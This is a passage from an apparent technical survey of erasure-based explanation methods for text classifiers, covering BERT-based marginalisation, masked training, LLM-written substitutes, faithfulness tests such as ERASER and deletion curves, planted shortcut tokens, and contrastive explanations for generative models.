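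In the paper's example, a classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the probability to 0.890, which makes the comma seem to express praise. Averaging over replacements, weighted by their likelihood under BERT, is meant to avoid this. Replacing the comma with "a" left the probability at 0.977. Replacing it with "not" lowered it to 0.457, but BERT gave "not" a likelihood of only 0.002, so it hardly affects the average.

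BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, but Kim and colleagues skipped every word with a likelihood of 0.00001 or less, which left an average of 791 candidates per position and hardly changed the scores. Explaining a 20-token review this way still takes about 16,000 runs of the classifier, compared with 21 for deletion.

Kim and colleagues tested the scores on 700 film reviews by replacing the highest-ranked tokens, up to a fifth of the text, with words drawn from BERT. The area under the resulting deletion curve, where lower is better, was 0.4972 for marginalisation, 0.5170 for the unknown-word token and 0.5284 for the padding token. Words that human annotators had marked as neutral scored 0.053 on average with marginalisation and 0.175 with padding. Kim and colleagues did not test plain deletion.

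In a further experiment, they trained BERT a little more on film reviews, so that it became better at guessing missing words in them. In one sentence, the score of "film" then fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. They counted this as an improvement, since neither word expresses an opinion. But the result raises a doubt, because the scores changed while the classifier being explained stayed the same. Only the language model that supplied the substitutes was different.

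Harbecke and Alt proposed essentially the same method in the same year and found that it gives quite different explanations from deletion. The correlation between the two sets of scores, averaged across sentences, was 0.60 for judging sentence pairs, 0.52 for sentiment and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The low figure for grammaticality makes sense because deleting a word can itself make a sentence ungrammatical.

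One of their examples is the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending." Of the methods they compared, only those using sampled substitutes gave "forced" a high score. The substitutes included "warm", "beautiful" and "wonderful", each of which turned the prediction positive, while "cold" and "old" left it negative. When "forced" is deleted, the rest of the sentence is still scornful enough for a negative label. Both results are correct, because the classifier does not need "forced" to label the review negative, but a kinder word in its place would have changed the prediction.

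### When the language model puts the same word back

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, object that marginalisation often fails to remove the word. When they hid a single word, BERT's top prediction was the original word 49% of the time in film reviews, 59% in sentence pairs and 65% in paragraphs with questions. The average likelihood of these correct predictions was 0.81 to 0.86.

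The original word contributes nothing to the score, since putting it back restores the original text. Only the other words count:

$$P(c \mid x) - P(c \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{w \neq x_i} p(w \mid x_{-i})\,\big(P(c \mid x) - P(c \mid x_{i \to w})\big) \le 1 - p(x_i \mid x_{-i})$$

Suppose an earlier sentence raises the likelihood of "masterpiece" from 0.10 to 0.90, while the other three words keep their proportions. The score of "masterpiece" then falls from 0.35 to 0.04, even if the classifier gives the same four probabilities as before. Pham and colleagues give a real example: "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff." People consider "hot" important for seeing that this contradicts a sentence about racing cars. But BERT gives "hot" a likelihood of 0.9997, so the score of "hot" is close to zero for almost any classifier.

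Pham and colleagues conclude that an average likelihood of 0.81 limits the score to 0.19. This is true for differences in probability, but the limit is much looser for the log-odds that Kim and colleagues use. If the classifier's probability is 0.98, removing a word with a likelihood of 0.81 can still lower the base-2 log-odds from 5.6 to 1.9. The objection is strongest for words like "hot", which are almost certain in their context.

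Zintgraf and colleagues had described the same effect in 2017 and regarded it as an advantage. In their method, a pixel gets a high score only if it is both relevant to the class and hard to predict from its neighbours. A score of zero for "hot" is correct as a measure of how much the word adds to its context, but it misleads readers who take it to mean that the classifier ignores the word.

Leaving the original word out of the average would avoid the problem, but Pham and colleagues reject this because the remaining words would be implausible. That is true for "hot", but much less true for a word with a likelihood of 0.81, because the alternatives share the remaining 0.19.

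Pham and colleagues found that the test Kim and colleagues had used favours the method it was testing, since both take their replacement words from BERT. Pham and colleagues measured the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, once with words deleted and once with words replaced by words from BERT.

| Texts and test | Marginalisation | Plain deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, test deletes words | 0.473 | 0.424 |
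| Film reviews, test uses BERT's words | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs, test deletes words | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Sentence pairs, test uses BERT's words | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method wins the test that resembles it, so neither column settles the matter. Pham and colleagues therefore turned to tests of other kinds:

- **Retraining.** They removed the highest-ranked 10% of words from all film reviews and trained new classifiers on what was left. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% with the ranking from plain deletion and to 76.2% with the one from marginalisation. Removing random words lowered it only to 89.2%. At 20% and 30%, the two methods did not differ significantly.
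- **Random weights.** After they randomised the classifier's last layer, 71% of the deletion scores for film reviews changed sign, against 62% for marginalisation. Scores that depend on the classifier should change.
- **Human highlights.** Plain deletion agreed better with the words that people had marked in all three datasets. This concerns plausibility more than faithfulness.

Most of these differences are small, and the retraining results are nearly equal. This method did not do clearly better, though it should have, given that it needs hundreds of times more computation.

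Plain deletion may work so well because removing one word rarely disrupts a classifier. Deleting a single token lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on film reviews, 4.9 on sentence pairs and 1.1 on paragraphs with questions. LIME's random deletions, which remove about half of the words, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. When Pham and colleagues filled LIME's gaps with words from BERT, its rankings improved in every retraining test. With 30% of the words removed, for example, accuracy fell to 70.8% instead of 77.5%. Natural substitutes therefore seem worth using only when many words are removed at once.

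### Training the classifier on masked text

Hase and colleagues trained classifiers on masked texts as well as intact ones, rather than trying to make the masked input look more natural. Their method, Counterfactual Training, adds to each batch a second copy of every text, with 50% to 95% of the tokens masked at random and the label unchanged. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 points. On masked texts, the retrained classifiers were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones, and the choice of replacement for the masked tokens hardly mattered any more.

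Retraining also changed the explanations. For yes-or-no questions about a passage, Hase and colleagues used random search to find the tokens whose removal most lowers the probability of the classifier's answer. Removing them lowered it by 55.8 points in the ordinary classifiers and by 31.6 in the retrained ones. They argue that the larger figure is inflated because strange inputs easily push an ordinary classifier's confidence to extremes. That is plausible, but the retrained classifiers had also practised answering from whatever words were left, so they may really depend less on any particular set of words. The comparison cannot separate these two effects.

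The retrained classifier has different weights from the original and may rely on different words. An explanation of it therefore describes the system in use if a company deploys the retrained classifier, but not if the company keeps the original and retrains a copy only to explain it. Hase and colleagues criticise an earlier proposal that used a separate model for evaluation for this reason. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, raise the same objection to a more recent method that retrains the model before testing it, and consider the unmodified model the relevant one for an audit.

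The objection to marginalisation also partly applies to masked training. A classifier trained on masked text achieves the lowest possible loss by outputting each label's probability given the visible words. This equals the label's probability averaged over the words that might be hidden, weighted by how likely they are. An ideal classifier of this kind would infer "hot" from "air balloons", and its prediction would barely change when "hot" is erased. The classifier would do this averaging itself, without a separate language model.

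Masking can also be part of a model's training from the start. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, by replacing varying shares of the tokens with mask tokens and having the model restore them, so masked positions are ordinary inputs for it. There is no earlier version trained without masking that an explanation could fail to describe, but the approach does not help with existing classifiers.

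### Fluent rewrites and broken notes

Newer methods use a large language model to choose the substitutes. *LIME-LLM* keeps LIME's weighted sum, but instead of deleting words at random, it uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill masked gaps and leave all other words unchanged. Each text gets 20 rewrites, half meant to preserve the predicted label and half meant to reverse it. For example, "It's a masterpiece." might become "It's a triumph." to preserve the label and "It's a disaster." to reverse it.

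The paper scores the method by how well it ranks the words that people highlighted in 150 texts. Guessing would score 0.5. All the classifiers were built on BERT.

| Task | LIME | Integrated gradients | LIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.510 | 0.665 | 0.681 |
| Hateful or offensive posts | 0.336 | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Ungrammatical sentences | 0.255 | 0.540 | 0.598 |

The large gains over LIME are in plausibility, meaning agreement with human highlights, and not in faithfulness. The method may itself produce this agreement, because it is more likely to mask words that already have a high attribution, gives Claude a target label, and rules out synonyms of important words when the label should change. How Claude distinguishes positive reviews from negative ones can therefore influence the explanation of a different model. Using GPT-4.1 for the rewrites lowered the sentiment figure from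 0.681 to 0.578, so the explanations depend noticeably on which model writes the substitutes.

Ordinary LIME still produces broken text, and newer classifiers can make very confident predictions on it. For *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) trained a ModernBERT classifier on 467 hospital discharge summaries to predict whether a patient would stay longer than the median. They wrote a short artificial note about a 65-year-old woman with chest pain and had LIME make 500 masked versions of it. In 86 of them (17.2%), the classifier gave "long stay" a probability above 0.75. One version, which began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes, chronic disease", got 0.778.

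These predictions were not clearly wrong. The broken version still mentions diabetes, chronic disease, pain and nitroglycerin, and a classifier that adds up such words could reasonably predict a long stay. The paper gives no probability for the intact note to compare with the 0.778. The intact note was also unusual for this classifier, because all the training summaries came from patients with kidney stones and most were far longer. The experiment shows that high confidence does not mean the input is sensible, but it does not show how far masking distorts LIME's scores.

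Research on generative models has not settled on a replacement. *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses the end-of-text token, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses the padding token, and *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention instead. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that results depend on this choice and that methods should be compared using the same replacement.

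Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the choice between deleting and replacing words can affect the evaluation of an explanation. They kept the fifth of the tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts. Then they counted how often the kept tokens preserved the prediction better than a random set of the same size. For attention weights as an explanation of Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, this happened 86.4% of the time with deletion and 42.6% with replacement, so the same explanation looked either very good or worse than chance. On long film reviews, replacement gave the higher figure, 91.8% compared with 71.3% for deletion. For Qwen 2.5 on sentence pairs, the results were nearly equal, at 77.3% with deletion and 77.5% with replacement. They recommend reporting both figures and treating a gap between them as a measure of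 how uncertain the verdict is.

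## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Basu and Chakraborty kept the tokens that an explanation ranked highest and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. Other tests remove the highest-ranked tokens and measure how far the class probability falls, or remove every token in turn and plot the whole decline. These tests need only a classifier and its explanations, so they are easy to run and common. But because they erase words, they favor methods that also erase words to compute their explanations.

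### Three measures for one sentence

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two measures for a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that justify each label. Let $c$ be the predicted class, $r$ the highest-ranked tokens of a text $x$, and $x \setminus r$ the text without them. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = P(c \mid x) - P(c \mid x \setminus r)$$

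$$\text{sufficiency} = P(c \mid x) - P(c \mid r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the classifier receives the text without the tokens in $r$, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when the classifier receives only those tokens, so lower is better, despite the name. To set the number of tokens in $r$, DeYoung and colleagues used the average number that people had marked in each dataset. They also averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

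A deletion curve avoids the need to choose how many tokens to remove. It plots the class probability as tokens are removed from highest to lowest attribution, until none are left. A small area under the curve means that the probability fell early.

Take the earlier sentence "a slow but charming film", which a classifier labels positive with a probability of 0.80. Leave-one-out ranks "charming" first and "slow" last, because "slow" counts against the label. The norm of the gradient has no sign, so it could well rank "slow" first. With invented probabilities, the two deletion curves are:

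| Words removed | Leave-one-out order | Gradient-norm order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One | 0.25 (charming) | 0.93 (slow) |
| Two | 0.22 (but) | 0.45 (charming) |
| Three | 0.24 (film) | 0.55 (but) |
| Four | 0.20 (a) | 0.52 (film) |
| All five | 0.50 (slow) | 0.50 (a) |

Computing sufficiency also requires the probabilities for the kept words alone. Suppose these are 0.90 for "charming", 0.20 for "slow", 0.88 for "but charming" and 0.72 for "slow charming".

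| Measure | Leave-one-out | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Comprehensiveness, one word (higher is better) | 0.55 | −0.13 |
| Sufficiency, one word (lower is better) | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Comprehensiveness, two words | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Sufficiency, two words | −0.08 | 0.08 |

The gradient norm looks useless with one word and reasonably good with two, so the result depends heavily on the cut-off. It correctly identifies "slow" as a word that affects the score, but it does badly because all three measures give credit only for words that support the predicted class.

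### Why erasure methods have an advantage

No method can score higher than leave-one-out on comprehensiveness when the test deletes a single word, because leave-one-out's top word is by definition the one whose deletion lowers the probability most. This is not guaranteed when the test deletes several words, because words interact. A method still has a weaker advantage if it computes its scores with the same operation as the test. Pham and colleagues saw this when marginalisation and plain deletion each scored best on the test that resembled it.

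DeYoung and colleagues found that LIME, which deletes random sets of words, had higher comprehensiveness than gradients on six of seven datasets when applied to the same classifiers. For checking claims against source texts, comprehensiveness was 0.212 for LIME, 0.059 for gradients and 0.034 for random scores. LIME may have been more faithful, or it may have scored well because, like comprehensiveness, it measures the effect of deleting words. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies how removing attention layers affects explanations, chose LIME and KernelSHAP partly because such methods tend to do well in faithfulness tests, and then evaluated them with comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

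A method can even optimise its ranking for the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does this with deletion curves and with insertion curves, which add features instead of removing them. This is reasonable if the goal is to find which words to remove in order to change the prediction, because the ranking that changes it fastest is the best answer. The reasoning becomes circular when a good score is also taken to show which words the classifier relied on while the text was intact.

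The tests also have the problem of out-of-distribution inputs, to a greater degree than leave-one-out. Computing a deletion curve requires running the classifier on texts with half or nearly all of their words missing, whereas encoders such as BERT were originally trained with only about 12% to 15% of the tokens masked.

Finally, an explanation can score well without being faithful. If a classifier ignores its input, its predicted probability never changes, so every explanation gets a perfect sufficiency of 0. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found nearly this result in classifiers that had not learned an artificial task about punctuation. Plain gradients were the most biased method tested, favouring certain words or positions whatever the text, yet they and other methods had a sufficiency of 0.00. Comprehensiveness was also 0.00 and did not reveal the bias either. A comparison with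 randomly generated explanations would at least have shown that the test could not distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

### Masking words and retraining

One remedy is to retrain the classifier on the masked texts, as Pham and colleagues did in one of their tests. The result is hard to interpret because text is redundant. Even if an explanation correctly identifies "great" as important in "The movie is great. I really liked it.", masking that word leaves "liked", so the retrained classifier does just as well as the original.

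Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore repeat the explanation after each round:

1. Train a classifier, explain its predictions and mask the highest-ranked 10% of tokens in every text.
2. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and measure its performance.
3. Explain the new classifier's predictions and mask another 10%.
4. Continue until everything is masked, and compare the results with a run that masks random tokens.

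Once "great" is removed, a faithful method should point to "liked", which is removed next. Madsen and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried the same information about the label. The version that recomputed the explanation after each removal matched the ideal curve, but the version that computed it only once did not.

They summarise each experiment in one number. If $b$ is the performance with random masking, $p$ the performance with the explanation's masking and $b_{100}$ the performance on fully masked texts, the score is

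$$\frac{\text{area between } b \text{ and } p}{\text{area between } b \text{ and } b_{100}}$$

It is 100% if the first round of masking removes everything useful, 0 if the explanation does no better than chance, and negative if it does worse. These are some of the results, in percent, for an LSTM with attention and for the encoder RoBERTa:

| Task | Network | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
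|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | LSTM | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | RoBERTa | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| Sentence pairs | LSTM | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| Sentence pairs | RoBERTa | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| Questions about short stories (bAbI-3) | LSTM | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |
| Questions about short stories (bAbI-3) | RoBERTa | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

No method scores best in every case. Integrated gradients have the best score on sentence pairs with RoBERTa and the worst with the LSTM, and they take about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the extra computation is rarely worthwhile. Performance generally fell most in the first one or two rounds, which suggests that the methods are better at finding the few most important tokens than at ordering the rest.

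One problem with retraining is that masking can give the label away, because the explanations are for the correct label. If masking removes "bad" from negative reviews, where it supports the label "negative", but leaves it in positive ones, the new classifier can learn that "bad" means "positive". This can make an explanation look worse than it is. As with any retraining, the results describe the new classifiers and not the original one. The procedure also requires explanations for the whole dataset in every round, which makes slow methods impractical. Madsen and colleagues compared gradient methods and attention but no erasure method, so their results don't show whether gradient or erasure methods are more faithful.

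Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, replaced the repeated training with a single round. This round resembles the Counterfactual Training of Hase and colleagues, but the share of masked tokens varies from 0% to 100%. Madsen and colleagues can therefore run the whole deletion test on the finished classifier. They also check that masked texts have become familiar inputs, using a statistical test to compare the network's internal vectors for each masked test example with those for randomly masked validation texts. This test can detect unfamiliar inputs but cannot prove that an input is familiar.

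They tried nine methods on 16 datasets and found that erasure-based methods were generally more faithful than gradient-based ones, although the new training also improved some of the gradient methods. This is better evidence for erasure than the ERASER results, because strange inputs are less likely to account for the result. It is still not independent evidence, since both the erasure methods and the test mask tokens.

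### Planting the right answer

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) train a classifier to use particular tokens and then check whether an explanation identifies them. This avoids defining a token's importance by the effect of removing it. Real classifiers learn such shortcuts without being deliberately trained to. For example, sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews can learn to largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

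Bastings and colleagues took two datasets of film reviews and one of toxic comments and enlarged each by 20%. Each added example is a real text with artificial tokens at random positions and a label that depends only on those tokens. They used three rules:

- One token decides the label: "#0" means class 0 and "#1" means class 1.
- The same tokens decide the label, but only if a further special token is also present.
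- Both tokens are present, and their order decides the label.

For the two rules that need more than one token, they also inserted single special tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that a token on its own would be neither informative nor unusual.

They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rules. On test sets in which every text contained planted tokens, these classifiers were right at least 99.7% of the time, while classifiers trained on the original data were right 50% of the time. So the high accuracy must have come from the planted tokens.

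Two measures compare an explanation with the known answer. Precision is the share of planted tokens that appear at the top of the ranking, and rank is how far down one has to read to find them all. If the label depends on two tokens, which an explanation ranks first and seventh, precision is 0.5 and rank is 7.

The comparison covered LIME and 16 configurations of gradient methods, for both an LSTM and BERT. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even with simple rules, while a method that others had judged too simplistic worked very well for BERT. The results could change considerably depending on choices that papers often mention only in passing, such as whether to use the logit or the probability, whether to use the norm or the dot product, and which baseline to use for integrated gradients, so a claim like "gradients are unfaithful" is too vague to test.

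Madsen and colleagues object that a classifier may behave differently on texts with a shortcut than on ordinary ones. A method that finds the planted token "#0" can find a single decisive token, but in most reviews the evidence is spread over many words. Planted shortcuts seem most useful for ruling methods out, because there is little reason to trust a method on subtler evidence if it misses a token that decides the label by itself.

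Newer tests plant more complicated rules. Delaunay used 86 cases whose rules were logic gates, including "or" rules, for which either of two triggers is enough. KernelSHAP recovered 57.1% to 82.1% of the interactions between such triggers when it explained probabilities, and 89.3% to 100% when it explained logits. Because the rules were known, the difference shows that the choice of scale affected how well the method worked, not just the values of its scores.

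### Keeping the same amount of text

The tests above use only the ranking of the tokens. A test from 2024 also uses the scores, which it treats as probabilities. If a token has an attribution of 0.7, the test keeps its embedding with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise replaces it with zeros. It then measures how much the model's output changes. Another version instead removes the token with a probability of 0.7.

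Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this test favours methods with high average scores, because those methods keep more of the text. They ran it on Llama 3.1 8B, a generative model, using film reviews. Random scores kept about 80 words of a review on average, the gradient methods about 20, and Value Zeroing, an erasure method that blanks out a token inside the network, 8. As a result, random scores looked more faithful than plain gradients, getting 0.132 against 0.087 on the version of the test that keeps high-scoring tokens, where higher is better.

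Huang and Chan's correction raises all of an explanation's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. Suppose an explanation gives one word a score of 0.9 and four other words 0.1 each. It keeps 1.3 of the five words on average. Raising the scores to a power of about 0.41 makes it keep half of them. This turns 0.9 into 0.96 and 0.1 into 0.39, without changing how the words are ranked. Huang and Chan repeat this for 19 shares between 5% and 95% and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

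With this correction, all the methods beat random scores on the version that keeps tokens, averaged over five datasets, for both Llama and a Mistral model of similar size. The version that removes tokens gave less tidy results:

| Explanation | One model | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.517 |
| Gradient times input | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| Plain gradient | 0.878 | 0.490 |
| Random scores | 0.779 | 0.499 |
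| Value Zeroing | 0.766 | 0.516 |

Gradient times input clearly beat Value Zeroing on one model, but on the other it did worse than Value Zeroing and slightly worse than random scores. Huang and Chan's method, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average on this version for both models (0.919 and 0.520). On the version that keeps tokens, it did worse than most of the gradient methods.

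The correction removes a bias that would have made the comparison meaningless. But the test still fills the gaps with zero vectors, which no model receives in training. The methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the text. Huang and Chan do not know whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods rank the top words badly.

### Which methods come out ahead

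*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) compared several families of methods on three tasks and three types of network. According to *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), which includes the study, gradient methods did best overall across several properties, including faithfulness. For transformers, they also beat LIME on faithfulness alone. The study tested faithfulness by removing words, as did the ERASER comparison, in which LIME beat gradients. So erasure methods can lose such tests despite their advantage in them.

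Other comparisons are less favourable to gradients. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Enjoy the Salience*, removed tokens in order of attribution until the predicted label changed, and recorded the share they had to remove. The first three rows are for ordinary classifiers based on BERT, and lower is better:

| Order of removal | Film reviews | News topics | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 66% | 67% | 54% |
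| Gradient times input | 65% | 64% | 55% |
| Attention | 55% | 43% | 43% |
| Attention, after the change in training | 42% | 53% | 39% |

Gradient times input was barely distinguishable from a random order. The last row comes from an experiment in which Chrysostomou and Aletras trained the classifiers to attend to words that a keyword-extraction program rated as important. The classifiers' accuracy hardly changed, but across five datasets and four methods, the share of tokens that had to be removed fell significantly in 19 of 20 comparisons. The same formulas can therefore look more or less faithful depending on how the classifier was trained. The new training may have made the explanations more accurate, or it may have made the classifiers depend on fewer words, so that their predictions were easier to change.

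The rankings keep changing partly because some networks are closer to linear than others and some texts are more redundant. They also depend on the measure. A method that identifies two or three decisive words can do well when the test keeps only those words, but badly when it removes them and leaves plenty of other evidence. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

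Explanations can also depend on the random seed used in training. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of the same encoder on the same data with different seeds. They explained the predictions by passing the output score backwards through the layers, a method related to gradient times input, and kept only texts that all the selected copies labelled alike. When one class contained the name "John" and the other "James", the copies gave nearly identical explanations that pointed to the name. When they replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, the correlation of each explanation with the average of the others dropped to about 0.7 for that class, although the predictions were still perfectly accurate. A saliency map can highlight only words that are present,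 and in that class the decisive word was missing.

Madsen and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the faithfulness of several methods on the specific task and model, which is consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's view. The choice of test also matters, because two tests can rank the same methods differently.

### An audit of 1,000 decisions

An average can also hide what happens in a single case. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested erasure explanations of "typed decision models", which receive a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and return a probability for each answer in a single run. The texts were 1,000 short requests to a digital assistant in each of two languages. Brom removed the words in the order of their leave-one-out scores and compared the area under the deletion curve with that for a random order:

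| Model and language | Leave-one-out order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual, fine-tuned, Portuguese | 0.631 | 0.790 |
| Multilingual, Portuguese | 0.490 | 0.675 |
| Multilingual, English | 0.514 | 0.693 |
| English-only, English | 0.555 | 0.723 |

The ranking beat the random order in all four configurations, by 0.159 to 0.185. The test deletes words, as the method does, so the result mainly shows that the effect of removing words one at a time helps predict the effect of removing them together, which was not guaranteed.

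Two Portuguese requests show that the fine-tuned model's decisions differ in how much they depend on a single word. Given a request for the time difference between California and New York, the model chose the option for converting times with a probability of 0.997. Removing the word "horária" ("time", as an adjective) lowered that probability by 0.995. Given a request for notifications about events in a calendar, the model chose the option for setting a calendar entry with a probability of 0.9999. Removing any single word did not change this decision, and the area under the deletion curve was 0.998.

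Brom attributes the second result to redundant evidence. Redundancy explains why no single word mattered, but an area so close to 1 means that the probability also stayed high as the words were removed one after another. The model may prefer this answer when it has little text to go on. In another part of the audit, fine-tuned models given an empty text often chose the most frequent answer in their training data. Running the model on an empty request would help separate the two explanations.

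The classifier's confidence in a decision did not reliably indicate whether the explanation was faithful. The rank correlation between the predicted probability and the area under the deletion curve ranged from −0.38 to 0.25 across the four configurations.

For short texts, Brom also proposes a stricter comparison. If a request has at most eight words (longer ones are cut into eight pieces), the model can process every combination of kept and deleted words, up to 256 in total. These results are enough to calculate the deletion curve for every possible order, up to 40,320 in total, and measure how close the explanation comes to the best one. Unlike the area of the deletion curve alone, this comparison accounts for some predictions being hard to change in any order.

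The audit also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. A model fine-tuned to detect fake news in Portuguese lost 34.3 percentage points of accuracy when Brom removed the punctuation from all the articles, but only 0.7 points when he put them in lower case. A model trained without punctuation or capitals was right 93.1% of the time on such text, so the words contained most of the necessary information, but the original model had relied on punctuation anyway. Here erasure answered a specific question about the whole dataset more convincingly than a ranking of words in one article could have.

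### Agreement with people

Many studies also compare explanations with passages that people have highlighted. This measures plausibility, and the results of DeYoung and colleagues show how far it can diverge from faithfulness. They scored agreement with a number that is high if the highlighted tokens come near the top of the ranking. For one classifier of film reviews, they found:

| Explanation | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness |
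|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 |

Apart from random scores, the methods rank in opposite orders in the two columns. This does not always happen, since LIME was ahead on both measures for sentence pairs. The measures disagreed sharply for a classifier that read reports of clinical trials. Attention agreed with the highlights far better than random scores did (0.506 against 0.014), but removing the words it ranked highest did not lower the classifier's probability. The classifier was not very accurate, and it may have made little use of the passages that doctors considered decisive.

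Highlights are also an imperfect standard for plausibility, since annotators agree only partly on what to mark. An explanation that matches the highlights may not help anyone predict what a classifier will do or find out what is wrong with it. To test whether it helps, researchers need a different experiment, in which people predict the classifier's output on new texts, or try to correct its errors, with and without the explanations. Madsen and colleagues likewise argue that faithfulness is not enough for practical use and that researchers should test explanations in their intended application.

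Bastings and colleagues describe a developer who suspects that a sentiment classifier associates the names of particular people with a label. The developer looks at four explanations of one sentence that contains "eastwood". The gradient norm gives this token the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME give it the lowest, and integrated gradients gives it a score in between. The gradient norm has no sign, so a strong influence against the predicted label would account for both the highest score and the lowest ones. A developer who doesn't know this and sees only one coloured map may draw the wrong conclusion. The suspicion can be tested by replacing the name and running the classifier again.

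## Classifiers built from generative language models

Many of the classifiers discussed so far have a final layer that outputs one number per class. A generative language model such as Llama instead computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts these logits into probabilities for the next token. To use it as a classifier, someone writes a prompt whose natural next token is a class label.

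### From next token to class

The prompt might be "Is this film review positive or negative? Review: a slow but charming film. Answer:". Zhang and colleagues choose a label token for each class, read off its probability as the next token, and rescale these probabilities so that they add up to one. If $S_c$ is the logit of the label token for class $c$, the result is

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_{k \in \text{labels}} e^{S_k}}$$

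Rescaling the label probabilities to sum to one is equivalent to applying the softmax over the labels instead of the whole vocabulary. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.56 and "negative" 0.14, with the rest going to other tokens. The rescaled probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20. If erasing "Answer:" from the prompt lowers the original probabilities to 0.04 and 0.01, the rescaled ones don't change. "Answer:" therefore scores zero in an explanation of the rescaled probability, but very high in an explanation of the original one.

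When a label consists of several tokens, Zhang and colleagues suggest adding up the tokens' log-probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities. Each extra token can only lower the total, so long labels are at a disadvantage.

The instructions and any worked examples in the prompt can also receive scores. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* reports high scores for words such as "Sentence" and "Question" that only label parts of the prompt. In one test, Llama 3.2 1B had to name a space probe's launch year from a passage about the probe. Its answer was garbled but included the right year. Changing the heading "Passage" to "Sentence" made the answer coherent, so the heading affected the output even though it contained no information about the probe.

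To explain a judgement about a review, it makes sense to erase only words in the review and keep the instructions fixed, which also requires far fewer runs. With 500 tokens of instructions and examples followed by a 30-token review, leave-one-out needs 531 runs for the whole prompt but only 31 for the review. Each run still has to process the instructions unless the program stores intermediate results.

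### Why one label and not another

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, score each token by how far it favours the model's output over one named alternative, the foil. Let $S_t$ be the logit of the output and $S_f$ that of the foil. The contrastive erasure score of token $i$ is

$$E^*_i = \big(S_t(x) - S_t(x_{-i})\big) - \big(S_f(x) - S_f(x_{-i})\big)$$

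Yin and Neubig erase a token by setting its embedding to zero. For the gradient methods, they differentiate the difference between the two logits:

$$g^*_i = \frac{\partial (S_t - S_f)}{\partial e_i}$$

The contrastive gradient norm is the sum of the absolute values in $g^*_i$, and contrastive gradient times input is $g^*_i \cdot e_i$. The contrastive erasure score and contrastive gradient times input both equal the plain score for the output minus the plain score for the foil, but the contrastive gradient norm does not, because the norm of the difference between two vectors is usually not the difference between their norms.

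In their main example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Plain gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, here "from". That token does call for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit equally well. Here are invented logits for the three verbs:

| Prompt | barking | crying | walking |
|---|---|---|---|
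| Complete | 12.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Without "stop" | 10.5 | 8.0 | 11.0 |
| Without "dog" | 9.0 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| Without "from" | 5.0 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

These logits give the following erasure scores for "barking":

| Word | Plain | Instead of "crying" | Instead of "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| dog | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
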